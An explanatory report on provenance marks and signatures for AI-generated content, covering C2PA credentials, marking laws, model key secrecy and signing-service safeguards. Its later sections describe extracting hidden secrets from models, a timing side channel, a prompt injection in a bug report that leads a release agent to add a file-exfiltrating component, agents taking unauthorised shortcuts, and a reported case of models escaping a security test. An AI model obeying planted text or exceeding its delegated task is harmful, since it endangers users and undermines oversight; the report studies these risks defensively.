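The proofs by Lin and colleagues assume a secure hash function, a secure signature scheme and a way to hide messages in text so that they survive small changes to it. In the version with a secret decoding key, the hiding method relies on learning parity with noise, a mathematical problem that researchers believe is hard to solve. This version tolerates changes to a fixed share of each block. The fully public version tolerates changes to a share that shrinks as the blocks get longer, and the beginning of each block must be unchanged.

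Both versions measure closeness by comparing the bits at each position in the two texts. Replacing one word with another of the same encoded length changes only a few bits, but inserting a word shifts the rest of the block out of line with the original. The verifier can realign in later blocks, but a full rewrite would still remove the mark.

The paper contains no implementation or timings, and the scheme would probably need long texts. A 256-bit hash and a 512-bit signature take 768 bits, and the theory requires them to be a small part of each block. If they made up a tenth, the block would have 7,680 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 131,072 takes 17 bits, so each block would need about 450 tokens, and the two blocks needed for one check would take about 900. Real texts would probably have to be longer, because the data for recovering edits takes more space and a model's choice of token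 usually contains far less than 17 bits of randomness to hide data in.

Many chat replies are shorter than that, and code or factual answers may be too predictable to carry a signature at any length. Lin and colleagues believe signatures that also tolerate inserted and deleted words are achievable. These would survive real editing much better, but they would still need enough text to carry them.

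## Which provenance marks are used, and what does the law require?

Companies that generate images, audio and video mostly mark them with Content Credentials or invisible watermarks. A Content Credential is a signed record attached to the file that anyone can check, but it is easily lost. An invisible watermark is harder to lose, but often only the company that made it can detect it. By December 2026, the European Union, California and China all required machine-readable marks on at least some generated content. None of them requires a cryptographic signature, though California's rules favour a standard whose records are signed.

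### What a Content Credential contains

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021, writes the standard behind Content Credentials. C2PA (2026) dated version 2.3 to 5 January, and version 2.4 has followed. The record has three parts:

- The assertions are statements about the file, such as "a generative model made this image". One of them holds a hash of the file's content.
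- The claim lists a hash of each assertion.
- The signature covers the claim, and comes with a certificate that names the signer.

If somebody changes a pixel, the image no longer matches its hash. If they also change the hash, the assertion no longer matches the claim, and if they change the claim, the signature fails. The checking software must also have a list of certificate issuers it trusts, because anyone can make a certificate in Adobe's name.

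As with a signed answer or a signed training record, a valid signature shows who made the statements, not that they are true. In September 2025, Nikon revoked the certificates for its Z6III camera after a photographer used the multiple-exposure mode to get a valid credential on a picture the camera hadn't taken, without breaking the cryptography.

### One image, from the generator to a social network

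Suppose an illustrator asks an image service for a picture of a flooded street. The service generates the picture and hides a watermark in the pixels that encodes a number, say 58213. It then hashes the picture, writes its assertions, signs the claim and puts the record in the file. The service must add the watermark before hashing, because changing the pixels afterwards would make the hash check fail.

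The illustrator crops the picture in an editing program that supports C2PA. The program writes a second record with a new hash and lists the original picture, with its record, as an "ingredient". Anyone who opens the file can see both steps and who signed each one.

The illustrator then posts the picture on a social network, which compresses it and discards the metadata, including both records. Even if the network kept the records, the hash would no longer match, because compression changes the bytes. The network would also have to add its own signed record.

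A viewer can still find out where the picture came from by running a watermark detector, which reads the number 58213. The viewer can then use that number to retrieve the copy of the credential that the service has kept in an online store, which C2PA calls a manifest repository.

If the picture has no watermark, the service can search a store of fingerprints for one close enough to the picture's own. This kind of fingerprint is a short description of how the picture looks, and it changes only slightly when somebody resizes or compresses the file. It is unrelated to the trained fingerprints that identify a model.

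It is difficult to decide how similar two fingerprints must be to count as a match. Suppose each fingerprint has 64 bits and the store holds a billion pictures. If fingerprints were random and up to 6 bits could differ, an unrelated picture would have about a 1 in 220 chance of matching something in the store. If up to 10 bits could differ, it would match about ten pictures. Real pictures of similar scenes would produce more false matches than random fingerprints would.

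The recovered credential also describes the original picture, not the copy the viewer sees. Someone may have edited the copy to add a body to the flood, or copied the watermark onto a real photograph of another street. The detector would return a genuine credential in both cases, so the viewer needs to compare the copy with a stored image of the original.

### Text and model files

Text files have no obvious place for a credential. PyPI's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* describes a software library with the three methods in version 2.4. The HTML of a web page can contain the credential or link to it, and source code and configuration files can hold it in a marked block of comments. Plain text can carry it in variation selectors, invisible characters that normally adjust how the preceding character looks.

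Each of these 256 characters represents one possible byte, so a 10-kilobyte record adds about 10,000 invisible characters to a reply that may have only a few hundred visible ones. They can survive copying and pasting, but they are lost if a program removes unusual characters or someone retypes the text. For a chat reply, this is an ordinary signature stored in a more convenient place, but it lacks a watermark's tolerance for editing.

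Model files can also have credentials. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* recommends storing the credential in a separate file, much as OpenSSF Model Signing does. The credential's ingredient list can link each checkpoint to the previous one and to the dataset, as signed training records do. An image's credential can name the model that made it, so a user could in principle trace the image back through the model to a dataset.

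Developers should be careful about copying the guidance's examples. One of them lists SHA-1 as the hash function for a file of model weights, and researchers produced a SHA-1 collision in 2017.

### What the large companies attach

The table lists marks that companies had announced by the end of 2025. Companies change these features often, so the table shows the different approaches but is not a full list for December 2026.

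| Company | Marks | Who can check them |
|---|---|---|
| Adobe | Content Credentials on Firefly images and video | Anyone |
| Microsoft | Content Credentials on images from Bing Image Creator and Designer | Anyone |
| OpenAI | Content Credentials on images and Sora videos, and a visible moving logo on Sora videos | Anyone, except that only OpenAI can run its search for copies of Sora videos |
| Google | SynthID watermarks in images, audio, video and Gemini's text, and Content Credentials on some images | Anyone can ask the Gemini app about an image, but Google runs the detector |
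| Meta | A visible label, unsigned metadata and an invisible watermark on Meta AI images | Anyone can read the label and metadata, but Meta runs the watermark detector |
| DeepSeek | Labels on generated content, as Chinese law requires | Anyone can read the visible labels |

A Content Credential is signed, so anyone can check it, but the public can check for a watermark only through the watermarking company's own service and must trust the result. In 2025, Google gave selected journalists and researchers access to a fuller SynthID detector.

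Provenance marking is weakest for text. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had built a text watermark but not released it, partly because rewriting could defeat it and it might stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language.

### How often the marks survive

Independent tests in 2025 found that platforms usually failed to label AI-generated content. In October, *The Washington Post* uploaded one Sora video with Content Credentials to eight large platforms. Only YouTube disclosed that it was artificial, and viewers had to open the description to see this. That autumn, *Indicator*, a publication about online deception, posted 516 generated images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled only about 30% of them.

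Both tests measured whether people saw a label. We can't infer from them how many files lost their credentials, because a platform may read a credential and choose not to show a label.

Watermarks don't depend on the platform's cooperation, but an attacker can remove them. UnMarker, a tool that researchers at the University of Waterloo presented in 2025, removes several kinds of image watermark without access to the detector. Google disputed how well it worked on SynthID.

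### The European Union

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark their output in a machine-readable format that discloses its artificial origin, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The Act exempts tools that only help with standard editing. Separate rules require people who publish deepfakes, or some AI-written text on matters of public interest, to disclose this to their audience.

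The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that reached the market on or after that day. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July, gave providers of older systems until 2 December 2026 to comply. Providers don't have to mark content that was already in circulation before 2 August, according to the law firm Cobalt's summary, *Digital omnibus on AI*, although the European Commission recommends it where feasible.

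The Act requires marks that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technology allows. Its introductory text lists watermarks, metadata, cryptographic methods, logs and fingerprints as possible techniques. It doesn't require a signature, so a provider could comply by using a watermark instead, if the watermark met those standards.

Independent experts wrote a more detailed code of practice, which the Commission published on 10 June 2026. An early draft called for several layers of marking because no single technique was good enough. The code is voluntary, but Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026). Under the Omnibus, the Commission can impose common rules if it finds the code inadequate.

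The Omnibus also gives the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for enforcement when the same company develops both the model and the product built on it, as with most large chatbots.

### California

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026, after the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) postponed it from January. On 30 September 2026, the governor signed SB 1000, which rewrote much of the Act and took effect immediately.

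According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the Act now applies to anyone who makes a generative system publicly accessible in California. Before SB 1000, it covered only systems with more than a million monthly users. Systems designed mainly as assistive technology are exempt until 2029.

Providers must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, where technically feasible. It gives the provider's name, the system and its version, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created the content or altered it. Cropping, resizing and similar small changes don't count as alteration. The disclosure can contain this information or link to a permanent web page that does. It must also be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, and must follow or be compatible with widely recognised industry standards.

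The Act doesn't name C2PA or require a signature, but these conditions are hard to meet with one mark. A Content Credential alone isn't permanent, because an ordinary upload can delete it. A company's private watermark is harder to remove but doesn't follow a recognised standard. The obvious answer is to use both, with a watermark that links to the credential, as in the picture of the flooded street.

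Providers must also offer a free tool that checks for their own disclosures, or direct users to a suitable third-party tool. They may limit access to prevent misuse, which is sensible because a detailed detector can greatly help a forger.

From 1 January 2027, large platforms must look for provenance data that follows widely adopted standards, according to the legislature's digest in BillSponsor's *California Assembly Bill 853*. CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025) adds that they must show users the data they find, including any digital signature, and must not remove it. If platforms comply, this will help Content Credentials more than anything the image generators can do. Makers of cameras and other recording devices must offer a hidden disclosure on models they first produce for sale from 1 January 2028.

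The European and California marking rules have much in common, and the chairs of the European group that worked on marking said in a California State Senate release that they were aligned. But California's disclosure and checking duties don't cover text, so a company that offers only a text chatbot must mark its output in Europe but not in California.

### China

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025, along with a compulsory national standard that sets the label format. They cover text, images, audio and video from companies that offer generative AI services to the public in China, including ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek.

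The measures require two kinds of label. The first is visible or audible, such as a notice at the start of a text or on a video's opening frame. The second is hidden in the file's metadata and records that the content is artificially generated, the provider's name or code, and a reference number. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them. The standard also has a spare field for data that protects the label's integrity, which providers can use for a signature if they choose.

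Without a cryptographic signature, anyone can edit the metadata or add a false label naming another company. China relies more on policing than on signatures. Its labeling measures forbid people to remove, alter or forge labels, and require users to declare generated content when they post it.

Platforms must check uploads for a hidden label. If the label is there, the platform tells viewers that the content is generated. If the label is missing but the user has declared the content as generated, the platform tells viewers that it may be generated. If there is no label or declaration but the platform finds other traces of generation, it marks the content as suspected of being generated.

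| | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Text, images, audio, video | Images, audio, video | Text, images, audio, video |
| Hidden mark | Any sufficiently reliable method | Provider, system, time and identifier | Origin, provider and reference number |
| Signature | One accepted method | Not required, but likely in practice | Optional |
| Must platforms check uploads? | Not under Article 50(2) | From 2027 | Yes |

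### Privacy, open weights and unmarked fakes

A mark that identifies a picture's source may also identify the person who made it. C2PA's guidance lets an image's credential include the prompt, which may contain private details. Even a reference number alone could identify a customer if the provider keeps it with the account records. Being identified is a real danger for an activist who publishes a satirical picture of a government.

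The usual reply to privacy concerns is that the company signs the credential, so the customer's name needn't appear. California law also forbids the checking tool from revealing personal information without the person's consent, and restricts what the provider may keep from files that people check. These measures don't remove the link between customer and output from the provider's own records, which a court or an intruder might obtain.

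Open-weight models leave a bigger gap, because users can run them with software that adds no marks. California deals with this through licences. If a provider knows that an identifiable licensee has modified a system so that it no longer complies, the provider has 72 hours to end the licence or send a notice. The licensee then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, so the process can take a week. If the licensee does neither or fails to report back, the provider must tell the state's attorney general.

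This could work against an established company, but an anonymous downloader can't be identified, and the law doesn't require providers to look for violations. Starting in 2027, California's AB 853, as enacted in 2025, also bars sites that host generative systems from knowingly offering ones that don't add the required disclosures. That may keep noncompliant copies off the main sites, but people can share the files elsewhere.

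The last objection is that marks make unmarked fakes more convincing. Suppose a feed contains 1,000 generated pictures and 1,000 photographs, and the platform labels 30% of the generated ones, as in *Indicator*'s test. A viewer who has learned to look for labels may trust all 1,700 unlabeled pictures, although 700 of them, or about 41%, are generated.

*SB 1000* (2026), from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reports a similar argument from the bill's author, that visible labels imply unlabeled content is authentic. The bill therefore dropped the duty to offer users a visible label. California's rules for cameras also address the problem by having genuine photographs marked, but that will take years because people keep their old phones. New legislation also prohibits deleting a digital watermark, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading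 AI framework just got stronger* (2026), though a ban will do little to stop an anonymous forger abroad. A checking tool can at least report "no mark found" instead of "not AI".

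## Can a model keep a key secret?

A language model can hold a key in its prompt or its weights, but it can't be trusted to use the key correctly or keep it secret. In the best recent test, a model often failed to finish the kind of calculation an authentication tag requires, and one wrong bit makes a tag useless. Models also reveal secrets that their developers trained or told them to hide. A signing service avoids both problems because ordinary software does the calculation and the model never receives the key.

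| Where the key is | What makes the tag | Who could get the key | How to replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The model | Anyone who can read the prompt or get the model to reveal it | Change the prompt |
| Weights | The model | Anyone who can copy the weights or get the model to reveal it | Retrain the model |
| Signing service | Ordinary software | Someone who breaks into the service | Change the key in the service |

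The one good reason to consider giving the key to the model is that a tag the model made itself might seem to prove that a model wrote the text. A signing service's tag doesn't prove this, because the service tags any string it receives.

### 196 steps to one hash

To make an HMAC tag, the model would have to calculate several rounds of a hash function exactly. Language models were poor at this sort of work in 2025. *CipherBank* (2025) tested them on classical ciphers, which people can solve by hand, and the best score was 45.14 out of 100. *AICrypto* (2025), a broader test of cryptographic skill, found that they were weak at calculating with large numbers.

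A model that gives a correct hash may not have calculated it. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) notes that a model may have memorised the hashes of well-known short strings such as "hello".

In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, calculate MD5 on strings that were not famous. MD5 is an old hash function, simpler than SHA-256. Tools did the arithmetic exactly, but the model had to call them in the right order and carry four 32-bit numbers from one call to the next, through 64 rounds and 196 calls.

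On one provider's servers, the model gave an answer in 34 of 105 sessions, and 21 of those answers were correct. Some of the other 71 sessions were development runs that the researchers had stopped. On another provider's servers, the same model never produced a correct hash in 73 sessions. The model's performance depended heavily on whether the software gave it its earlier reasoning back on every turn. Without that reasoning, the model usually failed within the first 12 to 24 steps.

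Even the better figure, 21 out of 34 or 62%, is too low for a MAC. HMAC with SHA-256 has to process at least four blocks, compared with one in this test. If each block succeeded 62% of the time, the model would get about 15% of tags right for a 50-character message. A 500-word reply needs about 51 blocks, which lowers the chance of a correct tag to roughly 1 in 50 billion. These estimates are probably too high, since SHA-256 carries eight numbers between rounds instead of four.

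Stronger models than gpt-oss-120b would probably do better. But tagging the 500-word reply would take nearly 10,000 steps, so a model that got 99.99% of steps right would still produce a wrong tag more than half the time.

Pai and Xian also removed the exact tools. Instead, a second copy of the model did each piece of arithmetic three times, and they used the majority answer. They report that this pair can calculate the hash but don't give a success rate for complete runs. Most failures came from losing track of the four numbers, not from bad arithmetic. In seven of the longer failed runs, the model skipped the same eight rounds.

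A developer could give the model a tool that calculates the whole tag, which would take an ordinary computer a few microseconds. The tool could then also hold the key, which would in effect make it a signing service.

### Building a cipher into the weights

A developer might try to build the calculation into the network instead of having the model work through the steps in writing, but training doesn't achieve this. In his talk *Deep Neural Cryptography*, Adi Shamir says that researchers have repeatedly trained networks on examples of AES encryption. The networks could memorise the examples but couldn't encrypt anything new, because a good cipher leaves no simple pattern to learn. AES can serve as the core of a MAC, so training a network to compute that MAC would face the same obstacle.

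It is possible to set the weights by hand. Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues (2026), in the paper *Deep Neural Cryptography*, built a network that calculates AES correctly, then showed that it gives away its key. AES begins by combining each bit of the message, x, with a bit of the key, k. The output is 0 if the bits match and 1 if they differ. A network can do this by calculating

|x − k|

This works when x is 0 or 1, but a network accepts any number. An input of 0.1 gives 0.1 when the key bit is 0 and 0.9 when it is 1. Later layers carry traces of that difference to the output. The attack recovered the key every time. *Assessing Geometric Security of AES Neural Realizations* (Kwangjo Kim, 2026) independently reported the same result for 1,000 random keys at each of the three AES key sizes.

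Gerault and colleagues also designed a protected version, which outputs zero when an input is too far from 0 or 1, and proved it secure. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography* (Kim and Lee, 2026) uses this rounding to recover the key of the protected AES-128 network with 128 chosen inputs. The paper also provides a fix for this attack, but whether the whole design is secure on real computers is still an open question.

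These attacks show that a cipher with a sound security proof can lose its key when it becomes part of a neural network. They don't show that a customer could extract a key through a chat service, because the attacks need an interface that accepts arbitrary numbers and a chat service accepts only text.

Checking a digital signature uses only a public key, so the model doesn't need to keep a secret. Researchers have designed networks by hand to do this.

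### What a model remembers from training

A developer could train the key itself into the model and leave the calculation to other software. Researchers have studied for years how well models memorise such strings, mostly out of concern about accidental leaks of private data. They distinguish memorisation, in which the weights encode a training text, from extraction, in which somebody gets the model to output it.

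Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced the standard test. They hid an invented secret, called a canary, in the training data and then compared the probability the model gave it with the probabilities of similar strings that were not in the data. They called the result exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the real one)

A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values. If the model ranks the real code first, exposure is about 13.3. If the model has learned nothing about the code, the real code typically ranks around 5,000th, which gives an exposure of about 1.

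Researchers put one random nine-digit number into five megabytes of financial news and trained a small network on it. The network ranked that number as the most likely of the billion possibilities, and a search algorithm found it with about 100,000 queries. The researchers also trained networks on the emails of Enron employees, which contained real credit card and social security numbers, and extracted three of the ten secrets they looked for.

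Common methods of preventing overfitting didn't help. Differential privacy, which limits how much any one training example can change the model, did work, but it increased prediction error by about 10%. It protects a key that gets into the training data by accident. A developer who wants the model to remember a key can't use differential privacy, because the model wouldn't learn the key.

### How the key appears in training

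How well a model remembers a secret depends heavily on whether it had to recall the secret or could copy it. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) trained models at OpenAI to write four-digit codes at the end of replies to bank customers. Some of the customers' messages included the code, so the model only had to copy it, while others had the code blanked out.

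Sixteen appearances in training were enough for the model to rank at least half of the codes first when the code was blanked out, but when the model could copy the code, exposure was still close to chance after 64 appearances. A model that reads screenshots showed the same contrast with 11-character codes. Four appearances were enough for the typical code to rank first among 20,000 candidates when the code was hidden, but 128 appearances had almost no effect when it was visible.

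A model that practises copying keys from its prompt probably won't memorise them, which is reassuring for a developer whose training data includes such conversations. A developer who wanted to store a key in the weights could do so by repeating it a few times during training. But the longer codes had only about 2⁴³ possible values, and a model that ranks the correct code first among 20,000 may still not be able to write it out.

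The tests are also easy to misread. In the bank experiment, codes that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.4 when every other code also appeared four times. When some of the other codes appeared more often, the median exposure of the codes that appeared four times rose to the maximum. A developer who tests a model and finds no leak can't assume the result will hold after the training data changes.

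### Does a partial leak matter?

*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports extracting much longer texts, including near-verbatim passages of books, from commercial models. Exact recall is harder. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026), a model that fills in blanks recovered 56% of the missing tokens but reproduced only 0.37% of the passages exactly. Much of the 56% is explained by clues in the surrounding words, which a random key would not have.

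A thief doesn't need the model to recall the key exactly. Suppose a model outputs a 128-bit key as 32 hexadecimal digits and gets one wrong. Changing one digit gives only 32 × 15 = 480 possible keys, and the thief can test each on their own computer against a genuine tagged message. With two wrong digits there are 111,600 possibilities, still few enough to test quickly. If the thief knows 100 of the bits, the other 28 leave about 268 million keys to try.

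The model, by contrast, has to recall every digit correctly each time it makes a tag. A key stored in the weights could therefore be too unreliable for the developer to use and still be easy to steal.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) warns that reproducing a training text doesn't prove that a model memorised it, since some texts are easy to predict. That is a fair objection to some claims about ordinary prose, but nobody can predict a random 128-bit key, so a model that outputs the key has leaked it.

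### Secrets that models were trained to hide

Most memorisation studies test models that were not trained to keep secrets. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a secret while refusing to reveal it. The first gave hints about a word such as "gold" without writing it. The second followed an encoded instruction in its prompt, such as an instruction to reply in Polish. The third answered as if it knew the user's gender but denied knowing it.

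A smaller language model then acted as an auditor and tried to discover each secret. Sometimes it saw only text, and sometimes it also had information from inside the model, such as the words that the middle layers seemed to be predicting. When the researchers asked the models directly for their secrets, the results were:

| Secret | What the auditor had to do | Best result from text alone | Result with the model's internals |
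|---|---|---|---|
| A word | Guess the word once | Rarely succeeded | Rarely succeeded |
| An encoded instruction | Make five guesses, scored for similarity in meaning | Over 90% | Better than reading the reply alone, but below 90% |
| The user's gender | Choose between two answers | Over 90% | Better than reading the reply alone, but below 90% |

The most successful methods started the model's reply for it or had the model write the user's side of the conversation. Training had made the models refuse when a user asked for the secret, and these methods avoided that situation. Examining the models' internals was less useful because a model may refuse without retrieving its secret. It helped more with ordinary questions, where the model was using the secret information.

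The hidden word was the hardest to recover because training had strongly suppressed it in English. Asking for it in another language raised the success rate. A key can also be written in many equivalent forms, so training a model not to write one of them wouldn't be enough to keep it secret.

In some ways a 128-bit key should be much harder to recover than these secrets. The auditors knew what kind of secret to look for, and a coin toss would identify the gender half the time, while a guess at a random key has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of being right. Hints don't help either, because a random key has no meaning to hint at. The methods for looking inside the model also produced only single words or short descriptions, and a key would take many tokens.

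In other ways the key is more exposed than the secrets in the study. An attacker can try thousands of exchanges and immediately confirm a key by checking it against a tagged message, while each auditor had a single exchange and couldn't be sure its answer was right. A model that calculated its own tags would also have to work with the key in its written reasoning, whereas most of the models in the study never had to write their secret down. The study doesn't estimate how often a key would leak, but it is good evidence that a model's refusal of a direct question isn't a reliable safeguard.

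### One secret byte in 80 trials

A model can also leak a secret without writing any of it. In *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning*, Green put a secret in an application's prompt and told the model never to reveal it. He then gave it a task that needed much more reasoning if a particular bit of the secret was 1 than if it was 0. The visible answer was the same in both cases.

The secret was one byte, and Green ran ten trials for each of its eight bits, 80 in all. The length of the hidden reasoning and the model's response time both differed with the bit. Anyone using a chat service can measure the response time.

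At ten trials per bit, a 128-bit key would take 1,280 requests. This is only a rough estimate because Green gives no error rate and designed the task to make the difference large. He had less success extracting the providers' own system prompts. The models had none when he used them through the developer interface, but they invented convincing ones when he pressed them. An invented key would waste less of an attacker's time than an invented prompt, because it would fail against the first genuine tag.

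Green thinks this leak is harder to fix than the replay of reasoning blocks, because better encryption doesn't affect it. A provider could have the model decide whether it is allowed to reason about a secret before it starts, but that decision can itself require reasoning. Making every reply take equally long would hide the difference, but simple questions would then be as slow as the hardest ones.

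### Every copy can speak as the original

If a model's key is in its weights, anyone who copies the weights also gets the key, even if the model never reveals it. When the weights are public, that includes everyone. They don't have to find the key to use it, because they can run the copy and have it tag whatever they like. A verifier can't distinguish those tags from the original model's. The developer also puts copies of the model on many servers, and each is another place to steal the key from.

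The developer can't easily recover from such a theft, because it has to train a new key into the model, replace every copy and stop accepting the old key. Trained-in fingerprints can be stolen the same way, but the developer needs each one for only a single test.

Copying a model's weights doesn't copy a key stored in its prompt, but someone may get the model to repeat the key, as researchers did with credentials in encrypted reasoning blocks. Encrypting the prompt doesn't prevent this, because the server has to decrypt it before the model can process it.

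The model's own tag also would not prove that the model wrote the text. A user could ask the model to repeat a paragraph from elsewhere and tag it, and someone who had extracted the key could make tags without the model. The one good reason for giving the model the key is therefore invalid.

### Refusals, protected hardware and short-lived keys

Training models more thoroughly to refuse to reveal a key does help, and the models in Green's replay tests mostly kept the secrets he told them to keep. But a single leak is enough to compromise a key. If a model revealed its key once in ten million replies, a service that sent 20 million replies a day would leak it about twice a day. A filter could block any reply that contains the key, but it would miss a key in an unfamiliar form and wouldn't prevent leaks through response times.

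Protected hardware is a better answer to copied weights. If the weights are decrypted only inside a protected processor, someone who steals the disk can't run them. Physical attacks such as TEE.fail weaken this protection, and the hardware doesn't control what the model writes. Protecting the weights is also a roundabout way to protect a key, because hardware that can protect hundreds of gigabytes of weights can protect a 16-byte key directly, without exposing it to the model.

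Short-lived keys are the most promising of these ideas. A server could derive a new key for each conversation and put it in the prompt, so a stolen key would work only in that conversation. This would protect other customers, but the customer having the conversation could still extract the key and forge the model's earlier replies. Preventing that forgery is the main reason to authenticate a returned conversation.

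The server would also need the key to check the tags, so it could make them itself, without the model's mistakes.

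## What if a model misuses a key, or a key is stolen?

A signing service prevents a model from copying a key, but a model that is allowed to request signatures can still get a valid signature for a harmful or false message. The developer can reduce this risk by limiting what the service signs and having a person approve the most important requests. If somebody steals the key, the developer has to get everyone to stop accepting it and work out which older tags are still trustworthy. That is much easier if the key changes every day and the service deletes old keys.

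### Automatic tags and requested signatures

A service can automatically tag everything a model emits, as providers do with reasoning blocks. Such a tag shows only that the text passed through the service. A developer can also give a model a tool for requesting signatures and let the model decide when to use it, for instance to approve a software release. Only a signature that the model requests reflects the model's decision, and someone may have tricked the model into making that decision.

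Automatic tags and requested signatures need different keys. Suppose a service uses one key for both, and a customer asks the chatbot to repeat "Release 4.2 is approved". The service tags the sentence automatically, and another program may accept it as a real approval. With separate keys, that program would reject the automatic tag.

### An agent can misuse a key it never sees

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that keeps keys away from an AI agent. The agent names the service it wants to use, and separate software adds the key to the request. The researchers looked for the key in places where the agent's code might find it, and checked whether the software would send the key to the wrong website. All 16 checks passed, including one that confirmed an authorised request still worked. The test was small, and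 was run by the company that makes the system.

The researchers also used their own judgement, rather than measurements, to score how serious several threats were with and without the system. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for a connection with more authority than it needs fell only from 20 to 15, because an agent that doesn't hold the key can still use it through the connection to delete files if the connection allows that.

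### A release agent misled by a bug report

Suppose a software company has an agent that prepares its releases. It reads bug reports, changes the code, builds the package and sends it to a signing service to be signed. A stranger files a bug report containing a paragraph that looks like an instruction from the company to add a component that sends users' files to an outside server. The agent treats this as part of its task, adds the component and requests a signature on version 4.2.

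| Check | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Login to the signing service | Whether the request comes from the release agent | Pass |
| Permission | Whether this agent may request release signatures | Pass |
| Automatic tests | Whether the program's existing features still work | Pass |
| Build record | Whether the package came from the company's code and build system | Pass |
| Signature check on the user's computer | Whether the company's key signed this exact package | Pass |
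| Review of the changes against the task | Whether anyone at the company asked for the component | Fail |

The first five checks pass because the package works and really is the company's own. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026) describes the same problem on supercomputers. When an outsider's text redirects an agent there, account security checks may still pass because the credentials are valid and the commands are permitted. The paper therefore argues for limiting the agent to the task the user delegated, rather than allowing it to do everything the user's account may do.

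Attackers can also pass these checks without misleading an agent. SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for secure software builds, describes a May 2026 incident in which attackers published 84 harmful package files through a software project's own release system. The files had valid signatures, and their build records correctly named the project's code and release process. But the release runs had failed, so an alert for packages published by failed runs could have exposed the attack within minutes.

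SLSA recommends build systems that isolate each build and prevent it from accessing the signing key, which would have blocked that attack. It also suggests that independent parties rebuild packages from the source code and compare the results. Neither measure would help with the misled agent, because the agent requests its signature in the normal way and the harmful component is in the source code, so an independent rebuild would include it too.

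A record of what the agent read would be more useful. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes signing such a record and linking it to the code change, so that a release system can compare the agent's work with its assigned task. In the example, a reviewer could trace the component to the stranger's bug report. As with signed training records, the record could still be false, and the paper reports no results from using the design.

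### How often agents exceed their task

Agents also exceed their authority when nobody is trying to mislead them. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 648 tasks, each with a permitted way to finish and a tempting shortcut that the agent was not authorised to take. Over 25,207 runs, the more capable models tended to overstep more often, and those near the frontier did so at rates of 43% to 61%.

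These rates are probably much higher than in everyday work, because the researchers chose tasks with tempting shortcuts. But for 86% of the tasks, at least one run succeeded without breaking the rules, so the tasks rarely forced an agent to overstep. A developer shouldn't assume that a more capable model will be safer with a signing tool.

Agents can also expose credentials through ordinary programming mistakes. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17,022 skills, which are add-ons that give an agent new abilities. Debugging messages caused 73.5% of the vulnerabilities it found, because agent software feeds a program's printed output back to the model. Anyone who found a leaked credential could have used it immediately in 89.6% of cases. Deleting a secret from the original skill often didn't help, because others had already copied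 the skill with the secret in it.

Developers have reported real incidents too. In February 2026, somebody published an unauthorised version of the coding assistant Cline after a weakness in a bug-sorting AI agent exposed a publishing credential. Rizwan (2026) says in *Post-mortem* that the software added to this version was harmless. Kainan and Hershman report that in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an internal security test and compromised systems at Hugging Face. OpenAI said the models had departed from their assigned tasks.

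A company can test its release agent before giving it a signing tool. *CredLeakBench* (2026), which tests whether agents give credentials to deceptive websites, pairs each deceptive request with a genuine one. A test of a signing agent should do the same. Otherwise, an agent that refused every request would look perfectly safe.

### Limiting what the service will sign

| Limit | What it prevents | What it costs |
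|---|---|---|
| A key that can't leave its hardware | An intruder taking the key away | Special hardware, and a spare in case it fails |
| A separate key for each task | An agent that signs test versions signing a public release | More keys to track and replace |
| Fixed message formats | Signatures on unrelated text, such as a payment order | A new format for each new kind of message |
| A limit enforced by a counter | A long series of bad signatures | Delays when an emergency needs extra releases |
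| Single-use permissions | Reuse of an approval for a different package | A new permission whenever the package changes |
| Human approval | Signatures on changes that nobody wanted, if the reviewer notices | Reviewers' time |

Hardware that blocks key export still signs whatever an authorised program sends it. An intruder who takes over that program can request signatures, but only until the company removes the intruder.

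With a fixed format, the agent can't send the service arbitrary bytes to sign. For a release, the service could sign only this message:

"release" ‖ product ‖ version ‖ H(package) ‖ H(source code)

The service should calculate both hashes itself, and it must mark where each field ends. This keeps the agent from using a release signature for another purpose, but it wouldn't block the harmful version 4.2, which would fit the format.

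A counter limits how much damage a misled agent can do. If the company normally makes one release a week, the service could refuse a third request in the same week. The agent could then get at most two bad releases signed that week, though one may be enough to harm thousands of users. Like the replay counters described earlier, this counter needs protection against somebody restoring an old value.

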